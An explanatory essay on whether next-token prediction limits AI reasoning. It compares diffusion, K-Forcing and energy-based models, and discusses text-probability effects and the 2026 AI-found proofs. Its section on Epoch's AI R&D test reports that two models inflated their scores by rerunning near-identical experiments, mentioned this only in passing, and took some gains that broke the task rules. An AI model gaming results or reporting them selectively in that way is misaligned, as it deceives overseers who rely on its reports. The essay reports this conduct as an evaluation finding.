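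Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, analyse this error separately from errors caused by an imperfect network. Here P is the true distribution of the block and Q is the distribution produced by independent draws. In the example, D(P ‖ Q) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, because Q gives each real city half its true probability. D(Q ‖ P) is infinite because Q produces pairs that never occur. A measure that averages over real texts can therefore make parallel decoding look much safer than it is.

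A checker could reject the false pairs and have the decoder draw again. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact checking of this kind needs, on average, at least

exp( D(P ‖ Q) )

draws per block. That is two draws for one pair of words. If a block contains ten such pairs and the checker has to accept or reject it as a whole, it is 1,024.

They tested this in an artificial language with blocks of eight bits, where one bit almost always had to equal the parity of the other seven (whether their sum is odd or even). When they drew the bits independently from the exact probabilities, nearly half the blocks broke the rule. Hiding some tokens again and redrawing them can reduce such errors, but Zhang and colleagues show that this does not always produce the right distribution.

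The harm from drawing several words in the same step depends on the text. Two distant words may be almost independent once the rest is visible, so drawing them in the same step does little harm. Tang, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *K-Forcing* that in the worst case, where no group of tokens ever splits into independent parts given the rest, even a perfect masked model must reveal one token per step to get the distribution right. It then needs as many passes through the network as a left-to-right model.

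### Drawing several tokens jointly

K-Forcing avoids the independent draws by supplying the randomness in advance. The network takes the text so far and k random numbers between 0 and 1, and returns the next k tokens in one pass.

In the toy language with the texts ab, ba and bb, two random numbers are enough to determine a text. The first token is a if the first number is below 0.44, and b otherwise. After a, the second token is always b. After b, it is a if the second number is below 0.5, and b otherwise. For example, 0.3 and 0.2 give ab, while 0.7 and 0.2 give ba. Because the network has both numbers from the start, it can compute the first token while selecting the second, so it can always avoid writing aa.

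Tang and colleagues train the network to imitate an existing left-to-right model, the teacher. The network first learns to turn one random number into the token the teacher would choose with that number. A new network then learns to do two of these steps in one pass, and another learns to do four.

The table compares models of about 100 million parameters that continued web texts by 960 tokens. GPT-2 Large scored the continuations by perplexity, and another language model picked the better of two.

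| Method | Passes | Perplexity | Preferred to the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right teacher | 960 | 42.6 | |
| Masked diffusion, one token per pass | 960 | 65.2 | 42.4% |
| Masked diffusion, two tokens per pass | 480 | 224.1 | 26.6% |
| K-Forcing, two tokens per pass | 480 | 32.8 | 46.9% |
| K-Forcing, four tokens per pass | 240 | 25.0 | 39.4% |

Masked diffusion's text became much worse when it generated two tokens per pass, as the theory suggests. K-Forcing lost less quality and, at four tokens per pass, ran 2.4 to 3.5 times as fast as the teacher. The judge rated its text worse as its perplexity fell, so low perplexity was again a poor guide to quality. Tang and colleagues did not test reasoning, but since K-Forcing copies a left-to-right model's distribution, it can at best match that model's ability at a higher speed.

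Speed comparisons also depend on how well optimised the left-to-right model is. Wang and colleagues cite reports of about 2.5 times the usual speed for open diffusion models at comparable accuracy, and up to 10 times for commercial ones. But *PreDiff-LM* (2026) found optimised left-to-right decoding faster than its own diffusion model at 32 steps. At eight steps, the diffusion model was about as fast as speculative decoding but produced worse text. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, which can preserve the main model's distribution exactly.

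### Models that score whole texts

Energy-based models, introduced earlier, give each whole text a score called the energy, and a lower energy means a higher probability. The main difficulty is still computing the normalising sum over all possible texts.

A residual energy-based model, such as the hybrid that Lin and colleagues tested, reduces this problem by correcting an existing left-to-right model Q:

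P(x) = Q(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is now the average of exp(−E(x)) over texts sampled from Q, so a moderate number of samples can give an estimate. To generate text, the system samples many texts from Q, weights each by exp(−E(x)), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

The imperfect model of the toy language gave ab, ba and bb probabilities of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, whereas the true probabilities are 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. Braverman and colleagues' single number could not correct this error. Energies of −0.10, 0.25 and −0.15 correct it by multiplying the model's three probabilities by 1.10, 0.78 and 1.17.

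However, this method can only choose among texts sampled from Q. If a correct proof has a probability of one in a million under Q, a thousand samples will almost certainly not include it, no matter how good the energy function is.

Some recent energy-based models still write from left to right. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each token has its own energy, which depends on the tokens before it. The network applies one block of layers repeatedly, and each application follows the slope of the energy. On web text, the model had a loss of 3.47 nats per token, against 2.92 for an ordinary GPT of the same width with 124 million parameters. A GPT that also reused a single block had a loss of 3.45, so most of the difference seems to come from reusing the block. Adding the energy raised the loss slightly.

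Energy-based transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a more standard transformer to compute the energy of a predicted token. The model can then use extra computation to lower that energy. Like NRGPT, the left-to-right version scores one prediction at a time, so it isn't a test of whether scoring whole texts helps reasoning.

### The cost of learning the distribution

Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to measure how much more computation diffusion needs than a left-to-right model to reach the same loss. Earlier studies estimated about 16 times as much, but they averaged each diffusion model's score over random orders, which the models do not use when generating text. Wang and colleagues instead calculated the exact probability of each text when the model always reveals the position where it is most confident. This lowered their own estimate from 17.8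 times to 12.8 times.

They also tested block diffusion, which writes blocks of tokens from left to right and fills in each block using masked diffusion. The last column is for a design in which one part of the network reads the finished text and another fills in the block.

| Text filled in at once | Extra compute, single network | Extra compute, divided network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8× | |
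| Block of 32 tokens | 9.6× | 7.8× |
| Block of 16 | 7.8× | 6.3× |
| Block of 8 | 5.9× | 4.6× |
| Block of 4 | 4.1× | 3.0× |

A model needs steadily less compute as it comes closer to writing from left to right. At the largest compute budget tested, the divided network with blocks of 32 still had a loss 0.30 nats per token higher than the left-to-right model. Accuracy across eight benchmarks broadly followed the same ranking as loss, with the left-to-right model first.

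A smaller comparison gives a similar result. On a standard collection of news sentences, *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) lists perplexities of 22.8 for a left-to-right transformer, 31.8 for masked diffusion and 28.2 for diffusion in blocks of four tokens. The paper's own hybrid of the first two approaches reached 22.4.

Masked diffusion can overtake left-to-right training when data is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened after many passes over the same texts. One plausible reason is that each pass hides different tokens, so the model has new predictions to make on the same text.

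### Reasoning in models of similar size

In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. The left-to-right model scored highest on all six tests of common sense and reading comprehension. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it solved 62.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 58.8% for masked diffusion and 65.8% for uniform-state diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them.

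The 65.8% score is the best evidence here that another training objective might help general reasoning, but it is weak evidence. The lead is about 38 questions out of 1,319, or roughly one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. All the models in this test wrote their answers from left to right, one token at a time, so if the gain is real, it comes from the training and not from a freer order of writing.

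Larger models are harder to compare because their training data differ. The base version of iLLaDA averaged 63.9%, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but after training to follow instructions, iLLaDA averaged 67.1% and Qwen2.5 averaged 77.1%. Nie and colleagues attribute much of the 10-point gap to the reinforcement learning that only Qwen2.5 received, and say that they did not make a fully matched comparison.

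Bie, Cao and colleagues have since scaled diffusion to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (2025). *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison with a left-to-right model, Qwen3 30B. The diffusion model and Qwen3 both have 30 billion parameters and use about 3 billion for each token. The figures for the fine-tuned Qwen3 are for its mode without extended reasoning.

| Test | Diffusion, base | Qwen3, base | Diffusion, fine-tuned | Qwen3, fine-tuned |
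|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 54.7% | 59.0% | 80.0% | 89.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7% | 31.0% | 46.4% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2024 | | | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | | | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.0% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 53.8% | 66.5% | 67.5% | 66.6% |

Over all 15 tests of the base models, Qwen3 averaged 64.4% and the diffusion model averaged 58.6%. Qwen3 had the advantage of more training data, with 36 trillion tokens compared to the diffusion model's 23.5 trillion. It also had the advantage of reinforcement learning before the fine-tuned models were tested.

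The diffusion model did better than Wang and colleagues' estimate suggests. If diffusion needed 12.8 times the compute at this scale, this one would match a left-to-right model trained with about a twentieth of Qwen3's compute, and would probably have scored much lower. Diffusion's compute penalty may shrink in larger models, or better training data may have offset it. The comparison provides no evidence that writing in a free order improves general reasoning.

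The same is true of Google's experimental diffusion model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page describes it as significantly faster than Google's previous fastest model. Gemini Diffusion scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on most programming tests, but lower on GPQA Diamond (40.4% against 56.5%). It scored higher on AIME 2025 (23.3% against 20.0%), a difference of one problem.

### Puzzles and the order of filling in

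In Sudoku, a model that can fill in cells in any order has an advantage over one that must write the grid from left to right. It can start with the cells that have only one possible digit, which makes the others easier. The left-to-right model may have to commit to a difficult cell before it has filled in the easy ones.

*Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) tested how the order of filling in cells affects puzzle solving by a masked diffusion model with 1 billion parameters. The model solved 76.6% of puzzles in the order that human experts use and 91.8% in a learned order. Filling in the cells with the most confident predictions first scored about five points higher than the human order. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 78 for a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters and 63 for a left-to-right model with 80 billion, though the two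 models were not matched. Neither had special training.

Order also matters when a model adds numbers, because carries move from the last digit to the first. Zhang and colleagues had LLaDA, an earlier 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, add ten-digit numbers in four settings. It was right 69 to 84% of the time when it filled in the answer from left to right, 87 to 94% from right to left, and 89 to 99% when it kept its most confident predictions first. Their explanation is that an imperfect model makes larger errors where it is more uncertain, and that early errors affect all later predictions.

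These tests restrict left-to-right models more than ordinary use does. A left-to-right model that can write out its working can also solve the easy cells of a Sudoku first, record them in any order, and print the grid at the end. Reversing the answer had a similar effect in the path-star task, making it easy. An unfavourable order mainly hurts when the model has to answer without writing out its working first.

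In mathematics and programming, letting a model choose its writing order can reduce the number of problems it solves. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual free order, based on the model's confidence, with strict left-to-right order in the same diffusion models. The free order was competitive with one attempt per problem but solved fewer problems with many attempts. After 1,024 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, LLaDA had solved 35 tasks only when writing from left to right and one only when using the free order. The larger the block in which the model could choose its order, the fewer problems it solved within a given number of attempts.

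Ni and colleagues trace this to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can go in different directions. The confidence-based decoder tends to skip these words and fill in easier text further on. When it returns to them, the later text largely determines which word fits, so the model explores fewer lines of reasoning.

Part of the problem may be the confidence rule rather than the free order, as *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) argues. The toy language shows how this can happen even with a perfect model that reveals one token at a time. Suppose the decoder draws a token for both positions, keeps the one with the higher probability, and then predicts the other again. It always keeps a b in the second position, which has a probability of 0.72, and always discards an a there, which has a probability of 0.28. As a result, the share of ba falls from 28% to 8%,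 while ab rises from 44% to 56%. The distribution would not have changed if the decoder had chosen the position before drawing the token.

A better rule might therefore recover some of the lost variety. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) reports that a learned order improved LLaDA on programming and reasoning tasks as well as puzzles. Ni and colleagues instead made LLaDA write strictly from left to right during reinforcement learning. It reached 89.1% on GSM8K, which compares well with more complicated methods that preserve the free order, and it could still fill in several tokens at once after this training.

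## What a gap would mean for reasoning ability

Changing the order of writing has done little for general reasoning so far, which raises the question of whether reasoning depends on matching human text at all. Two opposite arguments assume that it does. One treats the gap between models and human text as a sign that an ingredient is missing:

1. Language models and their decoders do not capture the joint probability of human text.
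2. General reasoning requires capturing it.
3. So language models lack general reasoning.

The other treats the gap as a harmless approximation:

1. Language models come close to the joint probability of human text.
2. A system that comes close reasons about as well as the people who wrote the text.
3. So the remaining gap takes away nothing that reasoning needs.

The opening premises can both be true. The model that gave heads a probability of 0.57 was close to a fair coin on any single token but easy to tell apart from one over a thousand tokens, and real language models may similarly be close to human text on each token but distinguishable from it over long passages. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether matching human text is necessary for reasoning, as the first argument requires, or sufficient for it, as the opposing argument requires.

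### Whether a perfect match would be enough

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents. Suppose 60% of written answers are 10 cents and the rest are 5 cents. A model that matches human text exactly would be wrong 60% of the time, and a perfect search for the most probable answer would be wrong every time.

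A prompt can help by indicating a better class of writer. If careful mathematicians get such problems right 98% of the time, and the prompt makes clear that one of them is writing, a perfect model is also right 98% of the time. But a prompt can't take the model beyond what people know. In 2020, nobody had a correct proof that smooth fluid flow can break down, so a text that announced one would most likely have continued with a mistaken proof, and so would a faithful model of the texts of 2020.

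Human writing also leaves out most of the search behind it. Suppose each approach to a kind of problem works one time in ten, and authors publish only the attempts that worked. Every published solution then opens with a successful approach, so a model that matched the published text perfectly would have to choose a successful approach immediately, which the authors could not do. A realistic model that can't tell the approaches apart chooses a good one 10% of the time. The published texts contain no examples of a writer noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. If the model could do that, and could recognise success, it would solve 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of the problems within 20 attempts.

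A model that exactly matched the joint probability of human text would repeat ordinary human mistakes, but it would also solve some problems without the intermediate steps that people need. A close match guarantees much less, because a model can have a small average loss and still make a single wrong step that ruins a proof.

### Whether a match is necessary

No individual person matches the distribution of human text either. If one writer of the toy language always writes ab, the divergence of the population from that writer is infinite, because other people also write ba and bb. Mathematicians can reason even though what they write is a small and unrepresentative part of all text.

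A model's accuracy can also rise while its match to human answers gets worse. Suppose developers take the model that answers "10 cents" 60% of the time, as people do, and reward correct answers until it says "5 cents" 95% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 95%, but its divergence from human answers also rises, from zero to 1.14 nats. Jelassi and colleagues observed this in a real model, which solved more programming problems after reinforcement learning but became much worse at predicting the reference solutions.

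To reason generally, a model seems to need only to give a correct step enough probability wherever an argument can go wrong. This doesn't require matching human text, which is a good source of these probabilities only for steps that people often write down. On the path-star task, for example, models trained on correct answers did no better than chance on the one decisive step. This supports the claim that next-token training can miss particular steps, which is much weaker than the claim that models lack general reasoning.

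### Marks that text probability leaves on reasoning

If the approximation were harmless, a model's accuracy on a task with one right answer should not depend on how common that answer is as text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this on five models from the GPT-4 generation in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on three tasks that a simple procedure can solve.

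| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message whose letters have all moved 13 places in the alphabet | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Models also did better on more common tasks. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used them. For each of the other 22 shifts it decoded fewer than 3%, although the procedure is the same. Several models counted the words in a list most accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, because people write those numbers more often.

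McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) · P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor makes no difference. But a model's estimates are never quite exact. In one test, the correct message contained the phrase "were chanted for security reasons", referring to people's names, and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the sentence with "changed" is 1,000 times as common in text as the correct one, and the model scores its fit to the code at 1% of the correct sentence's. The wrong sentence then has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against 1 for the correct one, so its probability is 91%.

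The mistake starts with a small error in a conditional probability, which the frequency of the text turns into a wrong answer. This is good evidence against the harmless-approximation argument, but not evidence that generating text from left to right is at fault. McCoy and colleagues expect the same sensitivity in any system that models the distribution of text, which would include the diffusion and energy-based models.

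Training for reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write a hidden chain of thought before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on coded messages still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

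The frequency of the task now mattered less. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But it used far more hidden tokens on the rare version, and accuracy differed again on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and o1-preview, so these figures illustrate how the effect works but are weak evidence of its present size. McCoy and colleagues also suggest running a program as a remedy, which agents now do routinely. Code that moves letters 13 places works equally well whether or not the result is a common sentence.

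### Combining facts that never appear together

Written steps give a transformer more computation, and *Why think step by step?* argues that they also help it connect facts that rarely appear together in its training text. One text may describe the climate of Paris and another may mention that Paris is the capital of France, but few discuss the climate of France's capital in those words. A model can connect the two facts by writing "Paris" first.

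Suppose some texts mention the month and the level of a river, others mention the river and whether the ferry is running, and none mentions both the month and the ferry. April and October are equally common. The river is high 90% of the time in April and 10% of the time in October. A high river stops the ferry 90% of the time, and a low one 10% of the time. The correct probability that the ferry stops in April is

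0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that answers directly has no example to learn from, so its estimate tends towards the overall frequency, 0.5. If it first writes a river level for April and then predicts the ferry from that level, its estimate can reach 0.82. The paper compares direct answers with scaffolded generation, in which the experimenters specify which variables to fill in, and free generation, in which the model chooses them.

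As in some cases of the reversal curse, the training texts don't determine the direct answer, so a model could match their distribution perfectly and still answer 0.5. Writing the river level leads to the right answer only if the model has learned that the month stops mattering once the level is known. To learn that, the model has to generalise beyond the texts, because none of them contains all three facts together.

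Intermediate steps can also help a model match the distribution of text more closely. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) studies an artificial language with nested structure. It proves that a left-to-right model can sample this language exactly with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and that a model without such a memory needs a context that grows in proportion to the length.

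### The proofs of 2026

If language models can combine known facts into new conclusions, they should be able to find proofs that no text contains. In 2026 they did so for several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 copies of a model, working in parallel as agents, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

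In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The permanent of a matrix is the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of an n × n matrix, but the proofs show that none can compute the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound on circuit size of about exp((log n)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent, and OpenAI's gives about exp((log n)^(5/4)). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and Anthropic credits its model Claude with finding and formalising the proof and writing the paper.

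Under LeCun's formula, such results would be almost impossible if errors were permanent. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each. Even if one token in a million contained a fatal error, an agent's chance of writing 13 million tokens without one would be about two in a million. The agents must have made many mistakes that they or others later dropped.

Blind trial could not have found the proof either. Even if testing each combination took only one token, 130 billion tokens would cover every combination of only about 37 independent yes-or-no choices, and a long proof involves far more. The model had to put a good share of its probability on useful steps, even though no text contained the whole proof.

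OpenAI's staff still shaped the work by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After about 100 agents had solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians working on related problems helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely and the proofs differ significantly.

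### How much of this is next-token prediction

OpenAI's account measures the work in output tokens but does not describe the model's architecture, decoder or reinforcement learning. Descriptions of how laboratories train models give some indirect evidence. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or code. They then combine the experts' skills in one student model, which writes its own answers while the experts grade every token.

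Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains the advantage of grading every token of a model's own text. Ordinary fine-tuning also gives feedback on every token, but the model didn't write the text. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own text, but gives sparse feedback. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, a pass-or-fail reward gives one grade, while token-level grading gives 10,000. Because on-policy distillation uses the model's own text, it also trains the model to continue after its own mistakes, which teacher forcing never does.

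Grading each token only makes sense if the model assigns each token a probability, so the student models are very probably still next-token predictors, although their later training aims at good answers instead of typical human text. The models behind the proofs therefore likely wrote token by token, but OpenAI's account doesn't confirm this for its own model. None of these documents describes beam search.

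The organisation around a model can matter as much as its training. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so this tested long and exact execution more than discovery. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the same models had failed before Anthropic's researcher added a platform for coordinating many agents. The platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, with a plain-language description of each statement so that other agents could find and reuse it.

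Such a platform gives the system a memory and a division of labour that a single text lacks. Agents can also check each other's work. According to Anthropic, in a project on the Riemann zeta function, Claude had subagents review its proofs, look for counterexamples and re-prove a new result from scratch. It also had them search 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published the result.

An exact checker makes even a low success rate useful. If each independent attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, the correct proof would be hard to find among thousands of wrong ones. But OpenAI says the Lean translation came after the agents had found their solution. Although the agents could run code while working, they apparently judged most of the argument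 themselves, so the final check doesn't explain how they found the solution.

### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at a research task for which no exact checker exists. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a technique for training a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes.

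On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the rules of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments. If scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs of a useless technique will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its report mentioned them only in passing. The models evidently understood that the reruns would inflate their scores.

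The poor results may not show that next-token predictors lack originality, because carrying out an idea seems to have been part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training, also failed to match it, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The test also compares the models with a single human success, and people presumably try many training methods that fail and never publish them.

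The contrast with mathematics has several possible explanations. Sol and Fable 5 are weaker than the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and Epoch's agents had far less computation. Training experiments are slow and noisy, so an agent gets fewer and less reliable corrections than a mathematician who can check a step by reasoning. Epoch did not test a system that generates text without next-token prediction, so its results can't show that the factorisation caused the failure.

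### Which versions of the claim survive

The broadest version of the missing-ingredient claim is that a system trained on text can only rearrange what people have already written. Critics expressed this view in 2021 by calling language models "stochastic parrots". Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with the company's models in 17.4 million lines of Lean. This broad claim is false unless "rearranging" includes finding new proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The claim that token errors must ruin long chains of reasoning is also false for systems that can check and discard their work.

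The narrower claim that next-token prediction on human text is not enough by itself remains plausible. The accounts of the 2026 proofs describe agents with tools, shared notes and reviewers, and none reports that a base model wrote such a proof in one pass. The Fermat project offers some support, since the same models failed without better organisation. But if these additions supply what was missing, adding them did not require abandoning next-token models.

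LeCun claims that planning needs a world model. Success in mathematics is weak evidence against this claim as it applies to physical action, because a mathematician can test a step by calculation, whereas a robot has to predict what will happen when it pushes a cup.

Models may also lack something needed for open-ended research, where feedback is slow and no program can check whether an idea is good. Epoch's results are compatible with this, but also with ordinary weaknesses that better training could remove. To find out whether the factorisation is responsible, researchers would have to give a left-to-right model and a diffusion model the same data, rewards, tools and computation, then test both on a task like Epoch's.
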